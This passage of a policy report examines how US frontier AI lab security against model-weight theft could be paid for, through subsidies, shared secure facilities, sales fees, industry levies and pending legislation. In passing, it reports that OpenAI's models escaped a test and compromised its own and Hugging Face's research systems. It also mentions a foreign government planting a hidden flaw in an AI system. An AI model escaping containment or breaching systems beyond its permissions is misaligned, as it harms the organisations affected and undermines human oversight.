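Shared work can also save money. Suppose four developers each need a method of detecting tampered chips, and developing one costs $200 million. If each develops its own, they spend $800 million in total. If the government develops one method and spends $50 million per company adapting it, the total is $400 million. A shared program also helps when no developer wants to go first because its rivals could copy the result for free.

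Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a related problem using a mathematical model: an AI provider that serves several competing businesses may invest too little in safety because those businesses keep part of the benefit. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice. It does not cover theft or catastrophes, where even more of the benefit of prevention would go to people outside the market.

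Sharing also creates risks. If every developer uses the same tool, one flaw could expose them all, and a building that holds several companies' model weights would be an obvious target. Developers may also be reluctant to show their security weaknesses to the NSA, which uses software flaws for spying, or to keep their best models on government property.

The government might therefore build facilities that nobody uses. Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 and leaves open whether companies would adopt it voluntarily or under a legal requirement. The FBI had a similar problem when it paid for wiretap software that, by its own estimate, most landline switches still weren't running in 2006. An unused data center would waste much more money. A mandate would make developers more likely to use what the government had built.

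Providing security help directly is the use of public money least likely to pay for things that companies would have bought anyway, because a developer can't buy secret intelligence or a test attack by the NSA. Data centers are an exception, since developers already spend heavily on computing power. The government could charge developers market rent for its data centers and pay only for the extra protection.

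Shared facilities could also help smaller developers compete, depending on who gets access. If officials reserve the space for models they consider strategically important, the largest companies will probably fill it.

Some of this help could start before Congress agrees on a mandate. Intelligence agencies could begin sharing warnings within months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some security improvements relatively quickly with a coordinated effort, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. If the government waits for a mandate before planning secure buildings, developers will have to comply before the buildings are ready.

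### Should taxpayers protect rich companies?

Many people would object to spending tax money on companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors. Taxpayers would pay to protect trade secrets, while shareholders would keep the profits. CISA warns in its study that grants and tax incentives could leave taxpayers paying for the security of privately owned infrastructure for a long time. Some politicians want AI companies to pay the public instead. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill based on a proposed tax that would give the public an ownership stake in the largest AI companies, according to the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

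Supporters of public funding reply that the public receives much of the benefit. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government planting a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to find it. The same problem exists outside AI. NSTAC's *Measuring and Incentivizing Report* (2024), from the committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, found that some organizations spend much less on cybersecurity than the government believes the nation needs, even when the spending makes sense for the organization itself.

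Developers would spend too little on security if left alone, but that doesn't mean taxpayers should make up the difference. A mandate could also close the gap, and the company whose product creates the danger would pay. Chemical companies paid for their own fences and guards under the federal security program, although the people living nearby received much of the protection.

The case for public money is strongest for help that only the government can give and for research that every developer can use. It is much weaker for a leading developer's own guards and buildings. A subsidy for those could even reduce safety if the developer spent the savings on faster research, as the model by Jensen and colleagues suggests.

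Smaller developers are the hardest case. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a strict one also cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. A grant might keep a small developer in business and preserve competition. But the public may be safer if a company that can't afford to protect a dangerous model doesn't train one. Renting the company space in a shared secure facility would be a reasonable compromise, because it could compete without keeping the weights in a poorly defended building.

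## Paying for lab security through fees and regulated prices

AI customers, rather than taxpayers, could pay for lab security, much as electricity customers pay for security at their utilities. Setting a regulated price for each developer would probably fail in today's market, because customers could switch to another model. A uniform fee on all AI sales would be harder to avoid, and a much smaller levy could fund inspections and research that benefit every developer. How much security the money buys depends partly on whether developers are reimbursed for whatever they spend or receive a standard amount.

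### Could AI have a cost-of-service rate?

Under a cost-of-service rate, a federal commission would set the price of a developer's models and include security costs in it. Utilities can operate under such rates because they have exclusive territories, captive customers, fairly stable costs, and regulators who understand the business.

The usual reason for giving a utility an exclusive territory is that it is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, and two companies would split that quantity into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is:

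*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

AI seems to fit, since training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and answering everyone's questions for a year costs another $10 billion. One company could do both for $20 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and split the questions would together spend $30 billion.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this comparison is misleading. The best model is very expensive to train, but a rival can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost, and many of these later models are free. They also doubt that having more users gives a developer a lasting lead. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practice in virtual environments, which depends more on good engineers than on users' data.

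The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) are more worried about concentration, and warn that companies that own chips, cloud services and models could favor their own products and make it costly for customers to leave. Cheap open-weight models have nearly caught up since their article came out, which weakens their argument about models more than their argument about cloud services. But a market with a few powerful companies isn't necessarily a natural monopoly. One of McNish's (2026) proposed tests for utility regulation is whether a company has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough. No AI developer meets this test, because several still compete at the frontier.

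Congress could create exclusive rights anyway, but software is not naturally tied to a service area. To enforce those rights, Congress would have to stop other developers from selling to Americans and find a way to stop Americans from running models they had already downloaded.

A commission could let an AI developer charge more to cover security costs, but that would help little without captive customers, because the commission couldn't make anyone pay the higher price. Suppose a developer sells 4 billion units a year and needs 10 cents on each to pay for $400 million of security. If a quarter of its sales move to an open-weight model, it needs about 13 cents on each remaining unit, which drives away more customers.

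AI costs also change too quickly for ordinary rate cases. At the low estimate for SL5, a developer with Anthropic's 2025 finances would have needed a surcharge of about 17 percent of its revenue. If a regulator had approved that surcharge and left it in place, by the third quarter of 2026 the surcharge would have collected about $11.5 billion a year, ten times what the company would then have needed. Annual formula rates would be more accurate, but they could still become inaccurate within a year for a company growing this fast.

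Judging prudence would be harder still. Latitude Media's *The case for AI as a public utility* points out that AI requires expertise in complicated algorithms, huge datasets and rapidly changing hardware. A regulator could probably learn to judge whether spending on a shielded room was reasonable. But if it set the whole price, it would also have to decide whether a failed $10 billion training run had been reasonable. A regulated return can also encourage companies to buy too much equipment, so it might lead a developer to buy more chips and speed up the race that the security rules were meant to make safer.

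Regulating only the security charge wouldn't solve these problems. A surcharge is valuable to a utility because a commission fixes the rest of its price. An AI developer can already charge whatever customers will pay, so a commission's approval of a surcharge wouldn't let it collect more.

Goldstein and Salib think utility-style price rules would be especially harmful because the hope of temporarily high profits encourages companies to innovate. Some developers might still welcome the rules. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* describes a long-standing theory that companies often sought utility regulation because it steadied their earnings and reduced competition. So a leading developer that asks for a regulated price may mainly want protection from rivals.

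### What might make a regulated price workable

The case for regulated prices would be stronger if only one frontier developer survived. CNAS warns that an AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. A strict security mandate could push the market toward a single developer. In the high estimate for SL5, buildings, staff and research cost each developer $12.5 billion a year, whatever its size. Four developers would together spend $50 billion a year, four times what a single developer would.

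Sharing a secure data center would avoid much of the duplication without merging the developers. It would also meet another of McNish's tests, whether regulators can separate the monopoly part of a business from the competitive part. If the law required developers to keep their most dangerous models in one facility, they would be its captive customers, and a regulator could set the rent to cover the facility's costs. The developers would still compete on price. Regulating the rent this way is probably the most realistic use of cost-of-service regulation in AI, though developers would still have to cover the rent from sales, savings or outside funding.

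A government-run developer could set its own prices to cover security, as a city-owned power company does. But unless Congress banned private competitors, customers could switch to them, and taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall. Latitude Media counts more than $850 million invested in public AI labs, mostly nonprofits that develop open-source models. These labs are a poor precedent for paying for security because most of them publish their model weights.

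### The air passenger fee

Air travel is a competitive industry in which customers pay for security through a uniform charge. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a passenger fee to help pay for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens travelers. Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets the fee at $5.60 per one-way trip from a U.S. airport, up to $11.20 per round trip.

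The airline adds the fee to the ticket and sends the money to the TSA every month. Foreign airlines have to do the same, so a passenger can't avoid the fee by choosing one. An airline that fails to collect the fee still owes it, and airlines can't keep any of the money to cover collection costs. The money can pay for screeners and their equipment, background checks, air marshals, research, and security improvements at airports.

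The fee pays for screening that the government provides to all airlines, not for security they buy themselves, so no airline gains an advantage by spending less on screening. The closest equivalent in AI would be a fee that paid for government agencies to vet lab staff and run practice attacks.

Congress has also shown that a security fee can become a general tax. The TSA passenger fee was once $2.50 for each flight, up to $5 one way. When it rose to $5.60 in July 2014, TSA officials said the agency would get no more money because Congress had directed the increase to reducing the deficit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fliers to pay higher TSA fee to help pay down deficit* (2014). The law that raised the fee also repealed a separate security fee on the airlines.

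The law requires a set amount of the fee revenue to go to the Treasury each year before the TSA gets its share. The amount was $390 million in fiscal year 2014 and will reach $1.68 billion in 2027. The scheduled amounts add up to about $18.3 billion. Airports Council International's *Airports Support SAFEGUARDS Act to Strengthen Aviation Security* (2026) puts the money diverted so far at more than $13 billion. The fee is supposed to be "reasonably related" to the cost of the TSA's services, but Congress exempted the diverted money from that rule.

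The diversion has been hard to stop. Congress scheduled it through 2023, then extended it to 2025 and later to 2027, though in 2024 it cut that year's diversion by $800 million, roughly half. Both the Biden and Trump administrations proposed ending it, and the SAFEGUARDS Act, which airports support, would end it. If Congress does not extend it again, the money will go to aviation security from October 2027.

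The TSA can't always spend even its own share of the fee, because Congress must approve the spending in advance. During a government shutdown in March 2026, passengers kept paying the fee, but the TSA couldn't use the money to solve its funding problem, according to PolitiFact. An AI security agency with the same arrangement could lose its funding in a dispute unrelated to AI.

A higher fee does not necessarily pay for more security. The Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Spending* examined a plan to raise the airline passenger fee to $8.25, which would have brought in $20 billion over ten years without changing the TSA's projected budget.

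### A fee on AI use

Suppose Americans spend $200 billion a year on AI models, and a fund pays four developers $1 billion each per year for security, close to the low estimate for SL5. Raising that $4 billion would take a fee of 2 percent of sales, which would add at most 40 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. At the high estimate of about $16 billion per developer, the fee would be 32 percent, or $6.40. Many customers would then use less AI or look for ways around the fee, so the rate would have to be higher to raise the same amount.

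A fee on sales would also shift more of the cost to customers than a fixed bill would, because developers can more easily pass on a charge that rises with each sale.

Congress would have to choose what to charge for. There are three obvious candidates:

- **Revenue.** Companies already track it, and a percentage fee adjusts automatically when prices change. But a developer that keeps its best model for its own research would owe nothing on that model.
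- **Usage.** A flat charge per million tokens would also cover free services. It could quickly become too high, though. A charge equal to 2 percent of today's price would be 20 percent if the price fell by nine tenths.
- **Computing power.** A charge on large AI data centers would reach internal research. It would also fall on weather forecasting and other work that produces nothing dangerous to steal, unless Congress exempted it.

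Revenue is the best base for a fee on customers because it is the easiest to measure. A charge on computing power makes more sense if developers stop selling their most capable models.

Foreign developers should pay the fee on sales to Americans, just as foreign airlines pay one on flights from American airports. Cloud companies could collect it when they sell access to an open-weight model. A business that downloads the model and runs it on its own chips would pay nothing, since there is no sale. A 2 percent fee is unlikely to persuade many businesses to buy their own chips, but a 32 percent fee might.

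Collecting the fee from every seller could also charge the same AI use twice. If a software company pays a developer $100 for model access and resells it in a $150 product, a 2 percent fee on both sales comes to $5. Charging only the first sale would reduce the total to $2.

The fee would shift money from large developers to small ones if the fund paid every developer the same amount. With a 2 percent fee, a company with Anthropic's sales would collect about $1.4 billion for the fund and receive $1 billion. A developer with $4.6 billion in revenue would collect $92 million and also receive $1 billion, more than its security costs, which are roughly $800 million in the low estimate.

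### Levies for shared security

A levy could instead pay for a body that serves the whole industry. NERC, which writes the grid's security standards and helps enforce them, gets most of its money this way. It divides its budget among areas according to how much electricity each one uses, and utilities pass the charge on to their customers. Buyers can't avoid the levy by switching to another power plant, because it is based on the electricity they use, regardless of who generated it.

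FERC has to approve NERC's budget. In October 2025 it accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and the six regional bodies that work with it, according to WECC, the regional body for the western grid. FERC's review partly protects the people who pay NERC's charges, but it doesn't keep costs low. The American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups complained that the charges would nearly double, from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million by 2029. They asked NERC to keep annual increases below 10 percent, avoid duplicating federal work on cybersecurity, and show what its larger investments achieve.

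If NERC spread $153 million over the roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours the United States uses in a year, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours would pay about 38 cents. The levy is this small because it pays only for standards and oversight. Each utility recovers the much larger cost of compliance through its own rates.

The nuclear industry pays for its safety institute through membership dues. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO put its budget at about $110 million in a report published in May 2026 by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. INPO's board approves the dues each year, and each member's share depends on how many nuclear sites and reactors it has. Companies also lend employees to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and these employees make up about a third of its technical workforce.

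INPO grades every plant from 1 to 5. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says the institute had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance. The industry's shared insurer can read INPO's evaluations. The chair of the NRC called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

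Nuclear companies have strong reasons of their own to cooperate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and better operations save money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. At about $10 million per shutdown, two plants with six shutdowns each would lose more in a year than INPO's entire budget.

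AI developers would get less out of an institute like INPO. Preventing a theft doesn't make a model run more reliably, and a theft from one developer might help its rivals. Developers may also hesitate to lend engineers to a body that studies their competitors' weaknesses. INPO addresses this concern by keeping its reports confidential and forbidding members to use them for competitive advantage. CNAS recommends that the government clarify when antitrust law allows AI companies to coordinate on safety, and such an institute would need that clarification.

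A voluntary body can also struggle to recruit new companies. Of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Some of the others may join as they get closer to operating. But an AI developer could train a dangerous model long before it felt any pressure to join, so a security levy should be compulsory above a certain level of capability.

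An AI institute with INPO's budget would cost four developers $27.5 million each if they split it equally. It could inspect facilities, share warnings and develop common tools, but it couldn't build secure data centers. Splitting the cost in proportion to the computing power each developer uses for training would be fairer to small companies, and would still count models that are never sold. Foreign developers could pay as a condition of selling in the United States. Developers that publish all their weights could reasonably pay less, because those weights need protection only until release.

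The table compares workable versions of these arrangements.

| | Regulated rent for a shared secure facility | Fee on AI sales | Levy for a shared institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Secure space and computing power used | Revenue from US customers | Computing power used for training |
| Who holds the money | The facility | A dedicated fund | The institute, with a regulator approving its budget |
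| Foreign developers | Pay if they use it | Pay on US sales | Pay if they sell in the US |
| Open-weight models | Pay only if they use it before release | Pay when a cloud company sells access | Pay a reduced rate |
| What developers recover | Nothing directly | A standard amount after inspection | Shared services, not cash |

Money that goes straight to an institute, as it does with NERC and INPO, is harder for Congress to divert than money that passes through the Treasury.

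### Refunding actual costs or paying a standard amount

A fund that refunds whatever a developer spends gives it no reason to look for savings. A fund that pays a standard amount lets the developer keep what it saves. A fund can also combine the two methods:

Payment = standard amount + *b* × (actual cost − standard amount)

The developer gets back its actual cost if *b* is 1, while if *b* is 0 it receives the standard amount regardless of what it spent. It keeps 1 − *b* of every dollar it saves.

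Suppose a developer's engineer finds a way to build an equally secure enclave for $15 million less, but working out the design takes $5 million of staff time that the fund doesn't cover. With a full refund, the fund pays the developer $15 million less, so the developer loses the $5 million it spent on the design. With a standard amount, the developer keeps the savings and gains $10 million. If *b* is one half, it keeps half the savings and gains $2.5 million.

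Utility rates work partly like a standard amount, because a company can keep what it saves until its next rate case. Formula rates pass savings to customers much sooner, so the company has less reason to control its costs.

Setting the standard amount is hard when companies' costs differ. One solution is to pay each developer the average cost of the others, so its own spending doesn't affect its payment. In this example, three developers build equally secure facilities.

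| | Actual cost | Gain or loss with a full refund | With a standard $100m | With the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $80m | $0 | +$20m | +$35m |
| Developer B | $100m | $0 | $0 | +$5m |
| Developer C | $130m | $0 | −$30m | −$40m |
| Total paid by the fund | | $310m | $300m | $310m |

If Developer A then saves another $15 million, its own payment stays the same, while the payments to B and C fall by $7.5 million each. The fund therefore saves the full $15 million, and A still has a full incentive to make the improvement. However, the method would penalize C even if its costs were higher for a good reason, such as an older building. The developers might also agree to keep their costs high, since there are so few of them.

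If the fund pays a standard amount, a developer can also keep the money it saves by skimping on security where nobody notices. The fund should therefore pay only after independent testers have inspected the facility and tried to break in, and it should pay for repeat tests. Refunding the developer's full security costs reduces the temptation to skimp, but it could tempt the developer to label ordinary data center costs as security.

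When the first SL5 facilities were built, there would be no reliable cost data for setting a standard refund. The fund could refund most of the audited cost of those projects, publish the costs, and switch to standard refunds once several facilities had passed inspection. The early builders would need to know when the switch was coming, or they might delay cutting costs until after it.

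## Which funding arrangements could pass and last

As of December 2026, no general US law requires a frontier developer to reach a particular security level. California requires large developers to publish safety practices of their own design, and the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Congress is considering stricter bills, but none of the leading ones appears to offer developers money for security. Supporters of a funded mandate would therefore have to win votes for both the rule and the payment.

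### What developers already have to do

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). Under the law, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims (Singer, Bateman et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York's governor signed a similar law in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a bill that mirrors both, Springfield Business Journal reported.

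Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects "unreleased" model weights from theft and tampering. The act doesn't define "unreleased", which could mean weights the developer hasn't published or the weights of models it hasn't put on sale. Under the second reading, the duty to protect a model's weights would end when the model went on sale and became valuable to customers.

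The framework duty in the Illinois law begins on January 1, 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives January 2027, but that is when the act as a whole takes effect. In 2027 a large developer has to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the state's cost of administering the act. The only payments in the law therefore go from developers to the government.

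The act sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply by publishing a plan suited to SL2 and following it. If it promised SL4 and fell short, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are far smaller than the low estimate for SL5 of $1.1 billion a year, but they still give a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

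From 2028 an independent auditor, paid by the developer, must check compliance every year. The developer has to publish the auditor's report but may redact details that would endanger its security, so the public may learn little about how well it protects its weights. The reporting rule has a bigger gap, because it covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, in which case the developer must report it within 72 hours. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it.

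The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic supported it and sent representatives to the signing, Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported. It became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Evidently, a security law without funding can pass easily when companies write their own standards. The votes are much weaker evidence of how legislators would treat a law that required shielded buildings.

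At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies including the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Developers take part voluntarily, and Mills reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI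 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The government has also shown that it can suddenly impose costs on a developer through a binding order. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it couldn't quickly block only foreign users. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Mills mentions no compensation for the lost sales.

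### What Congress is considering

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. Mills reports that the agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The tests would measure how dangerous a stolen model could be, but not how hard it would be to steal.

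*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. The MONITOR Act would require a license before release. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. How much any of these bills would improve protection against theft depends largely on the rules the regulator would write.

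An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), deals with theft more directly. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models within six months, much as they do for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners based at the companies would check that these safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. The proposal doesn't specify who would pay for the examiners or the safeguards.

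Federal proposals that include money direct it to the government. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would have GAO audit the measures protecting model weights. Gaps in cost data make any reimbursement scheme hard to price, and the auditors could help fill them if they also collected cost figures.

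| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Security or disclosure? | Money for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure of the company's own framework | None |
| New York's law | Signed | Mainly disclosure | None evident |
| Illinois's act | Starts in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own plan | None, and developers pay a fee |
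| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary testing | None evident |
| White House commitment | Nonbinding | Voluntary audits and controls | None evident |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced | Government testing | None evident |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards | None evident |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | License before release | None evident |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Evaluations without binding standards | None evident |
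| Unsigned framework | Proposal | Required safeguards, including against theft | Not specified |

### How RAND compares the ways to regulate

The choice between a mandate and a voluntary program affects how much funding is needed. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches, drawing on their seven case studies, published research, and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They rated how well each approach avoids burdening the industry. The last column reverses this rating to show the size of the burden.

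| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Security approval for sales to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under government-enforced standards, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, and government testers would try to break into their systems. The institute could impose rising penalties or suspend a company's operations. Under industry certification, companies could choose whether to join, but members would have to follow the rules. Mitch and colleagues expect industry standards to be weaker than government ones, because strict standards would discourage companies from joining, though companies might take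 rules more seriously if they had helped write them.

The ratings are expert judgments, and the compliance column partly measures how many companies a program covers. A voluntary program scores lower when companies don't join, even though those companies aren't breaking its rules. The high score for government enforcement also assumes a capable regulator, which health care and chemical plants didn't always have.

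Mitch and colleagues don't rate ways of paying for security. Public money could ease only the financial part of a mandate's heavy burden, since a subsidized developer would still have to slow down for inspections and staff vetting. The Illinois law has the broad legal coverage of a mandate but keeps the burden light by letting each company write its own standards. RAND's comparison doesn't include this combination, which probably made the bill easier to pass and will probably make it less effective against spies.

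### Who would support a funded mandate

Large developers already publicly support some security rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, model hosts and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI made this proposal after its own models escaped a test and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also wants governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity, which could include subsidies. Its support for these measures doesn't mean it would accept an SL5 mandate.

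An unfunded mandate would burden smaller developers most because much of the cost is fixed. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could create barriers for these developers. The $500 million threshold in Illinois removes much of smaller developers' reason to object, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from having to secure it.

Developers that publish their weights would probably resist a fee on all AI sales, since they would help pay for secrecy they don't need. Digital rights groups could be skeptical of subsidies. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, point out that security best practices have long existed. It would be hard to justify paying some of the world's richest companies to follow them, although those practices fall well short of SL5.

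Consumer and safety groups want binding rules but have shown little interest in paying companies to follow them. Although Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had proposed the 25 percent tax credit for security research, it and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate in September 2026 asking for mandatory government standards and independent audits, but not for any payment to developers (ARI 2026). Public Citizen, which signed the letter, had earlier questioned why Duke's customers rather than its shareholders should pay for the utility's security program, and would presumably ask the same about AI companies.

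Taxpayers have no single position. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. These voters may not mind if security rules delay new models, and may see no reason to compensate companies for the delay. But the poll was about the pace of AI, so it is weak evidence of who voters think should pay for security.

Several of the proposals would give security agencies access to models and a larger role, but the agencies would need staff to do the work. CISA has already lost most of its chemical security team, so a mandate that gave it new duties without a budget could fail even if every developer could afford to comply.

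Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a strict bill, though President Trump could still veto it. Of the three most recent bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. A less detailed compromise may be possible. In September senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The secretary would have to judge what was reasonable, as a utility regulator does in a prudence review, but developers would get no right to recover the cost.

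Senate procedure makes it easier to fund AI security than to require it. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, while a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. Reconciliation can include taxes and spending but generally not rules whose effect on the budget is incidental. A tax credit or a fee on AI revenue could therefore pass this way, but a security standard probably couldn't. If Congress passed the credit first and the standard later failed, taxpayers would be paying for whatever security the companies chose.

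Congress could also offer AI developers relief from state laws, rather than money, in the law that imposes security mandates. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave utilities cost recovery in the same law that made the grid's security standards enforceable. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state AI laws for three years, though a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

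This offer costs the Treasury nothing, but it has become harder to make. The groups that signed ARI's letter want states to keep the power to go beyond federal rules, and none of the three recent bills overrides stronger state laws. Developers may also gain less from the offer than they once expected. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois substantially harmonized. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved for this purpose.

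### Splitting a $1 billion bill

Suppose a mandate costs four developers $1 billion a year in total. This is a modest mandate, since each company's $250 million is less than a quarter of the low estimate for SL5. The comparison rests on these invented assumptions:

- Each developer spends the same $250 million, whatever its size.
- Three large developers have US revenue of $65 billion each, and a small one has $5 billion. Nobody else sells AI models, so the market is worth $200 billion.
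- The 25 percent credit covers all compliance costs, and the Treasury pays it in cash to a company that owes no tax.
- The fee is 0.5 percent of revenue. It raises $1 billion, from which each developer receives $250 million after passing inspection.
- Nobody inflates costs, and administration is free.
- The figures leave out ordinary income tax and show each company's cost before it changes its prices.

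| | No funding | 25% credit | Full reimbursement | Fee on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers | Developers $750m, taxpayers $250m | Taxpayers | Developers, then mostly customers |
| Annual cost to the federal budget | $0 | $250m | $1bn | $0 |
| Net cost to each large developer | $250m (0.4% of revenue) | $187.5m (0.3%) | $0 | $325m (0.5%) |
| Net cost to the small developer | $250m (5%) | $187.5m (3.8%) | $0 | $25m (0.5%) |
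| Likely opponents | Small developers and their investors | Critics of corporate subsidies | Critics of subsidies, members worried about the deficit | Large developers, cloud companies, opponents of new taxes |

Without funding, the mandate barely affects the large developers but costs the small one 5 percent of its revenue. The credit lowers every developer's cost by a quarter, which leaves the small developer at the same relative disadvantage. If the credit only reduced taxes owed, the small developer would still pay the full $250 million if it had no taxable profit, while its rivals paid $187.5 million.

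Full reimbursement removes the disadvantage, but three quarters of the money would go to companies that could easily cover the costs themselves. It would cost about $8 a year per American household, which few people would notice. Opponents could still easily attack the arrangement because the largest payments would go to some of the country's best-known companies. If costs rose by 10 percent because developers had less reason to economize, the total would be $1.1 billion.

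The fee turns a fixed cost into one that grows with sales, so every developer pays the same share of its revenue. Each large developer pays $75 million more than it would under the unfunded mandate, and most of that money goes to a competitor. Large developers would therefore probably oppose the fee.

Their shareholders might do better under the fee, though. Under an unfunded mandate, shareholders would at first bear most of the $250 million, while customers would bear a larger share of a fee on sales. In the earlier model of four competing developers, a shared charge that rose with sales reduced each company's profit by roughly 40 percent of what it paid. At that rate, the $325 million fee would cost a large developer's shareholders about $130 million. The fee would be worse for them than the mandate only if they bore more than 77 percent of it. That could happen if many customers switched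 to models outside the fee, such as ones they run on their own chips.

Congress could also spend the $250 million that the credit would cost on reimbursing only the small developer. That developer's security cost would fall from 5 percent of revenue to zero, while the large developers would pay for their own security. To avoid using tax money, Congress could instead charge the three large developers about 0.13 percent of their revenue. They would dislike paying for a rival's security, but the charge would be about a quarter of the general fee. Congress would also have to decide whether it wanted another company to hold a dangerous model.

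The ranking depends on how much the required security would cost. At $10 billion a year, an unfunded mandate would cost the small developer half of its revenue, and the general fee would be 5 percent of every sale. Lawmakers could more easily leave a modest mandate unfunded than one that required SL5.

### Surviving after the vote

An unfunded mandate is the least exposed to budget fights, but it still needs inspectors and lasting legal authority. The chemical security program lapsed despite broad support, so a security law for AI would be more likely to last if it had no expiration date.

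The regulator's own budget could come from a fee like the one in Illinois. Each year the state estimates the cost of administering the act, charges each large developer a share and adds any deficit from earlier years. The charge can rise when the work grows, so the regulator depends less on general tax revenue. Developers would have good reason to watch the regulator's spending, as power companies do with NERC.

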